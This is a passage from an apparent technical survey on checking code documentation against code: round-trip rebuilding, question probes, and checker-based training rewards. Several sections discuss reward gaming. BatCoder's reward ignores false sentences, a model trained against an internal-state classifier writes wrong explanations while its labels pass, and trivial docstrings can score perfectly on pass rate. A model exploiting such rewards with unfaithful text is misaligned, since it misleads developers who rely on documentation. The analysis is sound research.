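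The figures are not error rates for documentation, however. If a project published these docstrings beside the faulty code, a docstring would be faithful if it described the bug and false if it described the corrected behavior. One method inserted text into a web page without escaping it, that is, without converting characters that a browser could mistake for code. A docstring from the detailed prompt stated that the method escaped the text. That matched the developers' later fix, but anyone who relied on it before the fix would have left the page open to attack. The same docstring described special treatment of null, which appears in neither version of the method.

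Zhao and colleagues instead wanted the docstrings for generating tests without showing the model the faulty code, and preserved bugs are harmful for that purpose. Half of the methods whose Gemini docstring preserved the bug (24 of 48) got at least one test that would pass only on the faulty version, compared with 7% of those whose docstring described the corrected behavior (13 of 198). More capable models may not solve this, because the models that wrote the most useful tests from correct code also wrote the most misleading tests from faulty code.

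### An accurate description that didn't help

A September 2026 experiment shows why a reader may need to be told a program's intended behavior. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) built a small access-control program whose `is_allowed` method applies the first matching rule in the order supplied. The intended contract was instead to apply higher-priority rules first and, when two rules have equal priority, to let one that denies access override one that allows it. Nothing in the program's behavior revealed this contract.

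The researchers asked a small Gemini model to add a method, `resolve`, that followed the contract. They gave it no documentation, documentation by a tool called OpenWiki, or their own description, which stated the contract:

| Documentation | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 4 |
| OpenWiki's account of the observed behavior | 0 of 4 |
| Description of the intended contract | 4 of 4 |

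OpenWiki's text correctly explained that the program processed rules in input order and ignored priority. A checker comparing the text with the program would have found no error, yet the text pointed the agent to the opposite of what the task required. It is unclear whether this did any harm, since the agent also failed without documentation. The researchers designed the program so that only their description contained the answer, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

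The description of the contract would have been dangerous for a different reader. An administrator, trusting that denials override other rules, might put a broad permission first in the list, and `is_allowed` would then let in people whom a later rule denies. Documentation for such a program needs to state the contract and also say that `is_allowed` doesn't yet follow it. Mining can supply only the statement about `is_allowed`.

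### Evidence about the intention

The project around a function often contains clues to what its author wanted. For the reordered list in `mean_top`, they might look like this:

| Source | Suggests that the docstring is wrong | Suggests that the code is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| History | A programmer replaced `sorted(xs)` with `xs.sort()` "to save memory" | The same change appears in a general cleanup, with no reason given |
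| Callers | They pass a copy of the list or rely on the new order | They go on to use the list in its original order |
| Existing tests | A handwritten test expects the new order | A handwritten test expects the original order |
| Maintainers | They confirm that they want in-place sorting | They accept the mismatch as a bug |

MPChecker found a mismatch between documentation and code in scikit-learn. According to the documentation of `lars_path`, a user who left out the data `X` had to supply a matrix called `Gram`, but the code raised an error if `X` was missing and `Gram` was present. A developer checked the project's history and concluded that the documentation was out of date. It now reads "If X is None, Gram must also be None".

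The code's error message also included a pointer to a separate function, `lars_path_gram`, for users without `X`. Someone had therefore considered this case and provided for it, which makes an accidental restriction unlikely. Similarly, the requirement in the `AutoReg` warning that `trend` be "n" and `seasonal` be False agrees with the "or" in the code. An explicit check with a message is good evidence of intention, much stronger than a side effect such as the sorting in `mean_top`, which a programmer can easily cause without noticing.

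Callers show which behavior people depend on, which may differ from what the author intended. Existing tests are informative only if their expected results came from somewhere other than the program. A test generated by EvoSuite, or revised by a model until it passed, would assert the reordered list whether or not the author intended the reordering, so it gives an agent no independent evidence that the code is correct.

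Maintainers can give the most direct answer, but their time is limited. Two of MPChecker's developers spent about ten minutes confirming each inconsistency before relying on it. Even so, one maintainer mistook them for an AI bot because their account was anonymous, and lost interest in a problem that the project had already confirmed. Checkers with many false alarms would quickly use up maintainers' goodwill.

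A model can collect all of this evidence and suggest which side to correct. When the evidence agrees, as it did for `lars_path`, reviewing the suggestion takes little time. But sometimes the programmer had no particular behavior in mind. Whoever wrote `mean_top` may never have thought about `k` = 0, in which case someone has to choose between raising an error, returning zero and warning callers.

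The evidence can also conflict. Suppose the author wanted `xs` to stay unchanged, but three other parts of the project now rely on the descending order. Correcting the code would break them, while documenting the sort would commit later versions to behavior the author never intended. The maintainers have to decide which is worse. Until they do, the docstring can say that the function currently sorts `xs` in place and that callers shouldn't rely on this.

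## Checking for omissions by rebuilding code and answering questions

The docstring of `mean_top` doesn't mention that the function raises a ZeroDivisionError when `k` is 0. Tests derived from its three sentences aren't meant to find this omission, because none of the sentences covers that case. An empty docstring produces no tests, so it can't fail any. CASCADE did report an undocumented return value in RustQuant, but only because its model had guessed the value wrongly.

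To look for omissions, a checker has to start from the program and test whether the documentation is sufficient for some task. Researchers have mainly used the tasks of recreating the code from the documentation and answering questions about the program without seeing it.

### The round trip

Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, used the first task to compare language models. A model describes a piece of code in words. The researchers then delete the code, put the description in its place, and ask the same model to fill the hole. The round trip succeeds if the new code passes the project's tests. For a piece of code *x*,

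round-trip correctness = (1 / (*N·M*)) × Σ sim(*x̂*, *x*),

where *N* is the number of descriptions, *M* is the number of times the model rebuilds the code from each, and sim is 1 if the rebuilt code *x̂* passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. The sum covers all *N·M* rebuilt versions. Most of the experiments used three descriptions and rebuilt the code once from each.

In one example, the deleted lines came from a function that skips items it has seen recently. They removed the oldest item from a tally, but only when the list of recent items was full. Gemini Pro's first description explained the tally correctly but left out this condition. Its second included the condition, and its third was wrong. Only the code rebuilt from the second description passed the tests, for a score of 1/3. A checker that looks only for contradictions could easily have accepted the first description.

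The model can see the surrounding code while it fills the hole, so it may succeed without any help from the description. Allamanis and colleagues therefore repeat the step with an uninformative comment, "TODO: Implement.", and subtract:

lift = (success rate with the description) − (success rate with the uninformative comment).

On a set of short programming problems, DeepSeek Coder rebuilt 40.2% of the functions from its own descriptions. It could have written about a tenth of the functions without them, so the descriptions gave a lift of 30.4 percentage points. PaLM 2-S, a weaker model, had a success rate of 8.3% and a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions didn't help. These models are old, but it is still necessary to subtract the success rate without a description. Otherwise, a description of an easily guessed function gets credit for information it doesn't contain.

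A description can also leave out everything some lines of code do and still pass, if the tests are too weak to detect the omission. The researchers took code from real Python projects and chose only lines that the projects' tests ran. They still had to discard about 40% of the candidates, because deleting those lines changed no test result.

A failed round trip is also ambiguous, because the error may be in either the description or the rebuilding. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses the losses to produce slightly altered programs for trying out a test suite. It has a model summarize a function in a few sentences and then rebuild it from the summary.

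### Three versions of the same information

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a formal specification to the loop. Each example has code, a docstring and annotations, which are logical formulas stating what must be true before and after a call. The code is written in Dafny, a language whose verification tool can prove that code satisfies its annotations. Clover runs six checks and accepts an example only if all of them pass. In one, Dafny checks the code against the annotations. In each of the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three parts from another, and Clover compares the result with the original.

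The researchers wrote 60 textbook programs and made faulty variants of each. The table covers the correct programs and two kinds of variant. In one kind, they altered only the docstring. In the other, they weakened both the docstring and the annotations, so that each described less than the code does. Each check had ten attempts.

| Check | Correct examples accepted | Altered docstrings rejected | Weakened docstrings and annotations rejected |
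|---|---|---|---|
| Prove that the code satisfies the annotations | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Write code from the annotations | 95% | 5% | 35% |
| Write annotations from the docstring | 88% | 90% | 50% |
| Write a docstring from the annotations | 100% | 57% | 7% |
| Write a docstring from the code | 100% | 90% | 72% |
| Write code from the docstring | 93% | 62% | 30% |
| All six | 87% | 100% | 100% |

The last single check is a round trip like the one Allamanis and colleagues used, but it starts from an existing docstring. On its own, it let through 70% of the weakened docstrings, presumably because GPT-4 filled in the missing part based on what textbook functions of that sort normally do. Repetition lets more of them through, because a check passes if any of its ten attempts succeeds. With only one attempt, it rejected 52% of the weakened docstrings instead of 30%.

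Writing a new docstring from the code and comparing it with the old one worked better, even though Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 often overlooked omissions when comparing two texts. Writing the new docstring from the annotations instead did worse, rejecting only 7% of the weakened docstrings, presumably because the researchers had weakened the annotations to match.

Clover accepted none of the faulty variants, but the programs are very simple and most software has no formal annotations. Clover also requires a docstring precise enough to determine one output for every input. In a collection of 50 Dafny programs by other researchers, 17 were outside its scope, mostly because they used helper functions. Of the remaining 33, it accepted 24, all of which were correct, and rejected nine, six of which were faulty.

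### Revising a docstring until the code comes back

Eghbali and colleagues, who want documentation from which someone could reimplement a function, built a tool called Documentary that writes it. The tool works in a loop:

1. A model writes the body of the function from its current docstring, its signature and the rest of the file. If the function has no docstring, the model works without one.
2. The same model compares the new body with the original and lists the differences. If it finds none, the tool keeps the docstring and stops.
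3. Otherwise, the model traces each difference to a sentence in the docstring and corrects that sentence, or adds one if the docstring doesn't cover the point.
4. The tool repeats these steps up to five times. If the versions still differ, the model deletes anything in the docstring that matches nothing in the code, and the tool tries once more.

For `mean_top`, the first body would probably look like this:

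```python
    if k > len(xs):
        raise ValueError("k exceeds the length of xs")
    return sum(sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:k]) / k
```

The original has no such check, and it sorts the list itself instead of a copy. These differences point to the two false sentences, so the loop should correct them. But both versions divide by zero when `k` is 0, so the comparison finds no difference and the revised docstring still contains no warning. Callers need that warning, even though someone reimplementing `mean_top` without it would reproduce the error unknowingly.

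Documentary would probably miss this omission anyway, because its prompt tells the model to ignore errors the code doesn't explicitly check for. Eghbali and colleagues included this instruction because the model has no information about which inputs are valid and might otherwise flag differences that never matter.

They tested the tool on 238 functions from 12 Python projects with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025. To judge the final docstrings, they had the model rebuild each function from its docstring and ran the project's tests on the rebuilt code. The rebuilt code gave the same test results as the original for 53.4% of the functions, compared with 34.0% when the model wrote a docstring in a single step. Longer functions were rebuilt successfully less often.

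The model passed too many of its own docstrings. Of those it labeled equivalent, only 66.4% led to code that behaved like the original in the tests. Elsewhere the paper gives this precision as 88.9% without explaining the difference. The tests could also miss differences in behavior, because a function qualified for the experiment if they ran half of its code.

In a second experiment, the model had to predict the results of 480 test assertions from a function's signature and docstring. The paper's abstract reports 12.8 to 24.5% higher accuracy with Documentary's docstrings, but the detailed results are different:

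| Docstring | Results predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.3% |
| Written by the model in one step | 70.2% |
| Written by Documentary | 74.2% |

Documentary gained 15.9 percentage points over the original docstrings and 4.0 over a single prompt. Most of the improvement came from having a model write a new docstring, and the loop added the rest.

Eleven programmers also tried the docstrings in a small study. They rated Documentary's docstrings more helpful than the originals for understanding the code (3.8 against 2.6 out of 5) and for changing it (2.9 against 2.2). They were no faster with them, averaging 6.48 minutes per task with either set.

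### Equivalent for which reader?

Eghbali and colleagues define a docstring as equivalent to a piece of code if a given model can generate that code from the docstring and the source file with the function's body removed. This definition makes completeness testable, but the result is specific to one model and one file.

If the model can guess a function's body from its name and the surrounding code, an empty docstring counts as equivalent. This can happen because more than half of the 238 functions had no docstring and the loop starts by trying to do without one. Documentary doesn't measure how much a docstring adds to what the model can already guess. A stronger model would guess more and need less text, but the people reading the documentation would know no more than before.

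A docstring that suffices for one model may fail with another. Eghbali and colleagues gave two other small models the docstrings that Documentary had marked as equivalent. GPT-5 nano rebuilt 89.6% of the functions correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rebuilt 74.7%.

False sentences can also go undetected if the model can rebuild the code without them. One of the paper's examples is a function that configures which other websites may send requests to a server. Documentary's docstring correctly states that the function uses an empty tuple if a certain setting is missing, but then adds "allowing all origins". The function appears to pass the tuple to a standard component of the Python library Starlette, where an empty tuple gives other websites no access. A model can rebuild the function perfectly from the words "empty tuple" alone, but someone setting up a server might also rely on "allowing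 all origins".

The round trip works best when the necessary information can't be guessed. Arman and Molybog, who built a program whose intended contract appears nowhere in its code, also varied how many of the five relevant facts their description contained. An agent got exactly as many tasks right as there were facts in the description, whether that was zero, one, three or five. A long description worked as well as a short one containing the same facts.

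### Rebuilding whole projects

Bae, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Your Trace*, present MemDocAgent, an agent that documents every function, every folder and the project as a whole. To measure whether the documentation contains enough information, they removed the bodies of 564 functions and had two other models rewrite them from the documentation and the signatures. They then inserted the new code and ran the tests. For comparison, they did the same with no documentation and with the original human docstrings.

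When an open model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote the documentation, 46% of the rebuilt functions passed on the first attempt. A different model scored the same documentation 0.92 out of 1 for truthfulness. Documentation can therefore be almost entirely true and still not be enough to rebuild the code, although some of the failures must be due to the models that did the rebuilding.

The success rate rose when the models also received the surrounding folder's documentation, and rose again when they received the whole project's. MemDocAgent's text did better than the human docstrings on this measure, which is not surprising because people usually write docstrings as short summaries for callers, who don't plan to write the function themselves.

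*From Reading Code to Reading Spec* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) proposed that programmers work mainly on natural-language descriptions of code. Its system, PROOF, keeps a description of every function and class. Developers read and edit the descriptions, and a model changes the code to match. To check whether the descriptions can be trusted, PROOF first rebuilds the entire project from them and runs the original tests.

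Each function's description has to fill in six fields:

- what the function is for;
- its inputs and outputs;
- general traits, such as whether it has side effects;
- the other functions it calls;
- the data it reads or changes;
- the errors it raises or handles.

A form like this can prevent omissions before any checking begins. Whoever filled it in for `mean_top` would have to write something about changes to `xs` and about errors, though not necessarily about `k` = 0.

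The score is the share of tests passed by the original project that the rebuilt one passes too. PROOF had three rounds, and in the last two it used failed tests to repair the code and the descriptions. RepoAgent, an older documentation tool, got the same number of repair rounds:

| Project | PROOF, first round | PROOF, third round | RepoAgent, first round | RepoAgent, third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
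| Flask | 84.9% | 100% | 4.3% | 94.6% |
| Seaborn | 83.5% | 100% | 30.0% | 51.3% |
| Pytest | 0% | 96.8% | 0.1% | 89.8% |

Only the first round measures the descriptions alone. In later rounds, feedback from failed tests can make up for very poor text, as when RepoAgent's score on Flask rose from 4% to 95%. The first round is also a crude measure, because in a closely connected project such as Pytest, one mistake in a central place can make every test fail even if nearly all the descriptions are good.

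Passing a test suite doesn't prove equivalence, though Zhang and colleagues describe the method as proving it. All three projects are also well known, so the model, Claude 5 Sonnet, very likely saw their source code in training and may have remembered some of what the descriptions left out. The researchers did not report how much of each project it could rebuild without the descriptions.

### Questions answered from the text alone

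In *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026) leave the code unchanged and use questions to check the text. They work on old business software that its owners want to replace. A model describes what the old software does before anyone writes the new version, so mistakes in the description can end up in the replacement.

A probe is a question about the program's behavior together with a reference answer taken from the code. The check has three steps:

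1. A model reads the code and writes the questions and reference answers. In some experiments, it phrases facts that a program analysis has extracted.
2. Another model call answers each question from the text alone and states whether the text contains enough information.
3. A further call compares the two answers. If they match, the verdict is agreement. If they don't match and the text seemed to contain an answer, it is a contradiction. If the information was missing or unclear, it is a gap.

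Fidelity is the share of questions that end in agreement. Four questions about `mean_top` might turn out like this:

| Question | Answer from the code | Answer from the docstring | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the result for `[3, 1, 2]` and `k` = 2? | 2.5 | 2.5 | Agreement |
| What happens for `[3, 1, 2]` and `k` = 5? | It returns 2.0 | It raises ValueError | Contradiction |
| What order is `[3, 1, 2]` in after the call? | Descending | Unchanged | Contradiction |
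| What happens when `k` is 0? | It raises ZeroDivisionError | None | Gap |

The omission that the round trip missed appears here as a gap, and the fidelity is 1/4. But that score depends on the choice of questions: adding six more questions about ordinary averages would raise it to 7/10 without any change to the docstring.

Because the questions are based on the code, they can miss false claims that appear only in the documentation, which is the opposite weakness to that of tests derived from text. If the docstring also claimed that `xs` may be a tuple, someone writing questions from the code might not ask about tuples. Erata and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for at least 15% of the questions to be about things the program doesn't do.

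### Using the answers to revise the text

The main experiment used CardDemo, a public credit-card application in COBOL, a language still common in banks. The researchers took 15 of its programs, totaling about 12,000 lines, and existing lists of requirements describing them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the questions, gave the verdicts and revised the requirements. It wrote new questions for each of seven revisions. The researchers used 911 other questions only to measure progress, and the model was never shown these when revising.

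| | Agreement | Contradiction | Gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 535 | 120 | 256 | 0.587 |
| After seven revisions | 806 | 46 | 59 | 0.885 |

Most of the original failures were gaps, and the revisions removed about three quarters of them. To see which part of the method mattered, Erata and colleagues also tried three variants:

| Method | Final fidelity |
|---|---|
| One revision | 0.784 |
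| Seven revisions in which the model rereads the code, without questions | 0.817 |
| Seven revisions with fresh questions each time | 0.885 |
| Seven revisions with the same questions each time | 0.908 |

Questions helped more than rereading the code. Part of that advantage may come from how it was measured, because the same model wrote both the questions used for revision and the final 911, and the two sets probably cover similar things.

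Reusing the same questions gave the best result on unseen questions, by Erata and colleagues' own measure. They nevertheless label this variant as overfitting because its documents did 3.7 points better on the reused questions than on the unseen ones. That gap doesn't mean the documents did worse on unseen questions than those from other variants. They ran each variant only once, so the 2.3-point difference between fresh and reused questions may be chance.

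### Why the score levels off

Each revision can also spoil text that was right. Let *F* be the current fidelity, *π* the share of failing questions that a revision repairs, and *r* the share of passing questions that it breaks. The questions that pass afterward are those that passed and survived, plus those that failed and got repaired:

next score = (1 − *r*)*F* + *π*(1 − *F*).

The score stops changing when repairs and damage balance, which means that *π*(1 − *F*) = *rF*. Solving for *F* gives

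*F*† = *π* / (*π* + *r*).

The researchers analyzed 13 of the programs, with 785 questions, leaving out two whose behavior depends heavily on other programs. The first revision repaired 204 of 322 failures (*π* = 0.634) and broke 24 of 463 correct answers (*r* = 0.052). With these rates, the balance lies at 0.634 / 0.686, or about 0.924. The distance from it shrinks by the factor 1 − *π* − *r* = 0.314 with each revision, so the formula predicts a quick rise and then almost no progress:

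| Revisions | Formula with the first revision's rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| 1 | 0.819 | 0.819 |
| 2 | 0.891 | 0.894 |
| 3 | 0.914 | 0.906 |
| 4 | 0.921 | 0.912 |
| 5 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 6 | 0.924 | 0.935 |
| 7 | 0.924 | 0.932 |

The match is partly luck. The formula assumes constant rates, but *π* and *r* both fell by roughly half, which left their ratio nearly the same. Erata and colleagues present the formula as an explanation of what happened, not a forecast.

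Further progress would have to come more from avoiding damage than from finding further errors. Before the last revision, 734 answers were right and 51 wrong. The revision repaired 37% of the wrong answers (19) but broke 3% of the right ones (21). If the first revision had broken half as many correct answers, repairs and new failures would have balanced at an accuracy of 0.96. The reviser returns the whole document each time and can change passages it wasn't asked to change, so a tool that let it edit only the relevant sentences might do better.

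### How good the questions and verdicts were

An expert compared 120 probes with the CardDemo source code and found 119 of the reference answers correct. The verdicts were less reliable, with 93 of 120 correct for the original requirements and 109 for the final ones. Some of these mistakes only confused gaps with contradictions. If we count only whether a question passed or failed, 105 of the original verdicts and 111 of the final ones were correct. The remaining 7.5% error rate in the final verdicts is still larger than the difference between fresh and reused questions. The expert started from assessments drafted by an AI system, which may have made agreement more likely.

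Five of the 30 edits the expert reviewed had introduced a false statement. Such an edit can raise the score, as an example from a related run shows. According to the original requirements, leaving the administrator's menu took the user to the sign-on screen, which was correct. The reference answer was wrong because it was based on a general routine that returns users to their previous screen and did not account for a line that first sets the destination to the sign-on screen. The reviser changed the requirement to match the reference answer, and the verdict went from contradiction to agreement.

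Specialists also disagreed about which omissions matter. In a later run, three of them reviewed 24 questions, and a majority classified eight as technical noise. Five specialists then reviewed 24 reported defects. A majority confirmed 15 and rejected seven, and the vote was tied on the other two. They nearly always agreed about data and business rules, with 34 of 35 votes confirming seven such defects. On ten findings about screens and navigation, their votes split 24 to 24. Some of them apparently expected the new system to keep the old screens and others didn't.

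An independent audit of another company's requirements gives some evidence that the questions reveal real problems. Failed probes flagged 77% of the requirements the auditors had criticized and 45% of the others. The audit wasn't exhaustive, so some of that 45% may be faulty too.

Erata and colleagues also applied the method to human-written documentation for Redis, a widely used database. The 600 questions turned up 13 contradictions and 242 gaps. The researchers inspected all 13 contradictions, and most concerned outdated or simplified descriptions. Nassif and colleagues likewise found that the documentation of Apache Commons IO was much more often incomplete than wrong. But many of the 242 gaps in Redis's documentation are probably deliberate, because it explains commands to users, while the questions came from the C code, so a fidelity of 0.58 doesn't mean that 42% of the documentation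 is defective.

### What each method rewards

The round trip rewards anything that helps a model write the same code, even details that callers don't need. Documentary's docstring for `soft_br` names the stored setting that the function changes, which is more useful to someone editing the program than to someone who only wants to convert a web page. By this standard, the ideal text would be the code itself. Allamanis and colleagues point out that a model could recite the code, and they limited descriptions to 128 characters, though for another reason. Documentary allows as many lines as the function has, and a higher limit made its results worse.

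When documentation is tested with questions, it scores well if it covers whatever the question writer thought to ask. Erata and colleagues direct the question writer toward observable behavior and forbid variable names, so copying code into a document doesn't raise its score. However, their comparison of answers is lenient. If the code has an exact limit and the document states only that the program checks the limit, the two can count as agreeing, even though a reader who needs the number would still have to look it up in the code.

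The form of the question also affects the score. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (2026) includes a task in which a model decides from the documentation whether a project has a certain feature. Even without documentation, a model can answer a yes-or-no question correctly half the time by guessing. As with the round trip, a fair score would subtract what the model gets right without the documentation.

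| | Rebuilding the code | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Finds an omission if | The model guesses the missing behavior wrongly | Someone asks about it |
| Misses a false sentence if | The model doesn't need it or ignores it | No question touches it |
| Depends on | Good tests, or a reliable comparison of two programs | Correct reference answers and verdicts |
| Encourages | Details of how the code works | Answers to typical questions |

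Documentary needed about 78,000 input tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) per function, which cost just under a cent at GPT-4.1 nano's prices. The functions averaged 16 lines, so this is roughly 5,000 tokens per line of code. One pass through the 911 CardDemo questions took 25 million tokens, or about 2,000 per line, because the model receives the requirements again with every question. The evaluations in the main experiment took 435 million tokens in total, excluding revisions.

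Unanswered questions are easier for a person to review than failed rebuilds. If the rebuilt program differs from the original, someone has to work out which sentence in the documentation caused the difference. A maintainer can judge an unanswered question, such as what should happen when `k` is 0, without reading any code.

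## Training writers on the results of automatic checks

Developers can use the results of an automatic check to improve the model that writes the documentation, as well as to correct a single docstring. They can remove text that fails the check from the training data, or have a model write several drafts and keep one that passes. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program gives the model's text a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring text more likely.

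### What each use demands of the checker

A filter for training data can be slow, because it checks each example only once. It is also acceptable for it to discard many correct examples, because commented code is plentiful. The amount of false text that remains matters more, and it depends mostly on the filter's recall. Filtering with Kang and colleagues' score, for example, would have lowered the share of inaccurate comments only from 20% to 15.8%.

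Filtering may also help less than one would expect. In *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization*, Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to summarize Java methods after using a similarity score to remove examples whose comments fit the code poorly. Their strictest filter removed more than half of the 1.18 million examples in one collection. The model's summaries stayed about as close to human ones as before, but this was also true when the researchers removed the same number of examples at random. They measured closeness by shared words, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries became more truthful.

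Choosing among drafts makes different demands. Let *p* be the probability that a draft is correct, *s* the checker's specificity and *r* its recall. The checker accepts a draft with probability

*A* = *p·s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*).

If a program picks at random among the accepted drafts, the probability that *N* drafts yield a correct choice is, according to Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*,

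(*p·s* / *A*) × (1 − (1 − *A*)ᴺ).

The fraction *p·s* / *A* is the share of accepted drafts that are correct. The rest is the probability that the checker accepts at least one draft, and only this part grows with *N*. If 80% of drafts are correct, the formula gives these results for a checker with CASCADE's recall and for a much stricter one:

| Checker | One draft | Four drafts | Any number of drafts |
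|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.21, specificity 0.96 | 77% | 83% | At most 83% |
| Recall 0.90, specificity 0.80 | 64% | 96% | At most 97% |

The strict checker rejects a fifth of the correct drafts. These false alarms would annoy a developer who had to read them, but they do little harm in training because another draft can replace a rejected one.

The formula is too optimistic because it assumes that every function is equally hard to describe. In Iyengar's example, a small model solves 27% of a set of math problems on an average attempt. With ten attempts at each problem, it would solve 96% of them if they were all equally hard. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Similarly, a model that misunderstands a function will probably misdescribe it in every draft.

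In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out that the same ceiling applies to training data made by keeping only outputs that pass a test. They also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm done by wrong answers that pass.

For reinforcement learning, a checker can be surprisingly bad. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a condition for learning from a noisy checker. It depends on the difference between the probability of accepting a correct output and the probability of accepting a wrong one:

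*J* = *s* − (1 − *r*) = *r* + *s* − 1.

If *J* is positive, training moves the model toward correct outputs, and the checker's errors mainly slow it down. If *J* is negative, training makes the model worse. The researchers confirmed this by training a small model to write Python programs with artificially corrupted test results. CASCADE's figures give a *J* of 0.17, and those for the filter by Kang and colleagues give 0.18, so training on either could in principle improve a model. DocChecker, which flagged a method's corrected documentation whenever it had flagged the faulty version, would have a *J* of about zero.

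But that result assumes the checker's errors are random, and real checkers make systematic errors. If a checker accepts every false statement about side effects, *J* is at most zero for those statements, even if it is positive on average. Training then rewards true statements about side effects no more than false ones.

The other constraint is the time and computing power that checking takes, since the checker has to score every draft during training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used a checker that searches the web to check each claim in a long answer. They cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds by running the checker's steps in parallel, with 32 graphics processors reserved for checking.

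Running programs can also be slow. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that execution nearly doubled the training time of two models. A reward from static analysis did as well as or better than one from execution overall for three of the four models they trained. However, *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends execution-based rewards for code generation wherever an oracle exists, with rewards for other qualities only when the code is also correct.

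### BatCoder: a reward from the round trip

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *BatCoder*, turned the round trip into a reward. (They are a different team from those behind DocPrism and MPChecker.) Their system trains one model both to describe code and to write it, and it needs only code to learn from:

1. The model reads a function and writes eight descriptions. The prompt asks for an explanation, an example call and the function's signature.
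2. A script gives each description a format score. The score is 1 for exactly the required format, 0.5 if extra text follows, and 0 if a required part is missing. The script cuts off the extra text and drops descriptions that score 0.
3. The same model rebuilds the code from each remaining description.
4. Another program rates the similarity of the rebuilt code to the original from 0 to 1. It compares how the statements in each version depend on one another, without running either.

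The rewards are

reward for the description = similarity × format score,

reward for the rebuilt code = similarity.

Training then compares each reward with others of its kind:

advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.

A positive advantage makes an output more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. With three descriptions instead of eight, the calculation could look like this:

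| Description | Similarity | Format score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required format | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | +1.17 |
| Extra text at the end | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | +0.10 |
| No example call | Not rebuilt | 0 | 0 | −1.27 |

The description with extra text led to the best reconstruction, but it earns little more than half as much as the tidy one.

No part of the reward directly measures whether the documentation is true. As with Documentary, a false sentence does not lower the writer's reward if the model still rebuilds the code correctly.

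BatCoder's best-known results are 83.5% on HumanEval and 81.0% on MBPP. Both benchmarks give a model descriptions of short programming problems and test the code it writes. The scores measure how well the model writes programs, not whether its descriptions are true. Training raised them only modestly, from 81.7% and 78.6%, and the HumanEval gain amounts to three more of its 164 problems solved. The improvement was larger in Ruby, where the score rose from 3.1% to 13.0%.

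One of the paper's two pieces of evidence about the descriptions comes from a smaller model that solved none of the Ruby problems before training. It solved 10.6% after full training, but only 1.9% when the researchers trained it to rebuild code without training it to write descriptions. Better descriptions therefore seem to help the model learn to program. They may have been more accurate, or they may just have followed the required format more often. The script drops descriptions that don't follow the format, so the model gets no practice from them.

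The other is a single example, a Ruby function that logs a user in to a website. After training, the model correctly wrote that the function opens the login page, fills in the email and password, and clicks a button. Xu and colleagues considered the untrained model's description much vaguer. But below the example call, where the output belongs, the trained model repeated its explanation. The format check accepted this, and BatCoder never runs the examples. The paper doesn't report how many false statements the model made before or after training.

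Rewarding similarity or format has also had mixed results for code. Ouyang and colleagues tested each reward separately, measuring similarity to a known solution, and often found no improvement over the untrained model. One model's HumanEval score fell from 88.4% to 86.6% with the similarity reward and rose to 91.5% with an execution reward. BatCoder could also use an execution reward, by running a project's tests on the rebuilt code.

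### Rewarding the internal state instead of the text

BatCoder's reward at least depends on the words the model writes. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, attached the check to a model's internal state, the numbers it computes while processing text. In their experiment with code, a small model read a function, wrote an explanation and then filled in labels for facts such as running time. A program supplied the correct labels. A simple classifier tried to predict these labels from the model's internal state during the explanation, and training adjusted the model so that the classifier would succeed. Training minimized the sum

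loss = *L*ₜₑₓₜ + *λ*₁ × *L*ₗₐᵦₑₗₛ + *λ*₂ × *L*꜀ₗₐₛₛᵢfᵢₑᵣ,

where the three terms measure errors in predicting the training text, in the labels and in the classifier's answers, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set the weights.

The classifier learned almost perfectly. With 12 kinds of facts, the score for how well the internal state matched the verifier was 98.6%, compared with 28.6% when training omitted the classifier's term. In a later run with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the score reached 100%, but the written explanations gave the right running time in only about 18% of the cases reviewed, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three possible answers.

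One of the functions was `selection_sort`, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place. Its running time is O(*n*²), meaning it roughly quadruples when the list doubles in length. The model's label was correct, but its explanation described a function that adds up a list in a single pass, which takes O(*n*) time and so only doubles.

Nothing in training rewarded the model for writing correct explanations. The text term rewarded it for imitating the explanations in its training data, which the researchers had deliberately paired with the wrong functions. The classifier's term affected only the internal state. Raising its weight from 1 to 10,000 made no difference, because the classifier was perfect after one pass through the data, leaving no error for the weight to multiply.

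The training data was mismatched, so the 18% does not estimate how often ordinary models misstate running times. The experiment does show that a check on the internal state does not reliably repair the text. Ananthula and Kumarappan propose using reinforcement learning to reward the text itself, but have not tested this.

### Rewards that useless text can earn

Rewarding the text creates a different problem, because a reward captures only part of what makes documentation good. The simplest reward is the pass rate, the share of a docstring's claims that pass their checks. A useful docstring with nine true claims out of ten scores 0.9, while a trivial one that says only that the function "processes its input" scores 1.

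Adding coverage, the share of the facts readers need that the text states, corrects this ranking. The harmonic mean combines the two in the same way that F1 combines precision and recall:

score = 2 × pass rate × coverage / (pass rate + coverage).

| Docstring | Pass rate | Coverage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten claims, nine true | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
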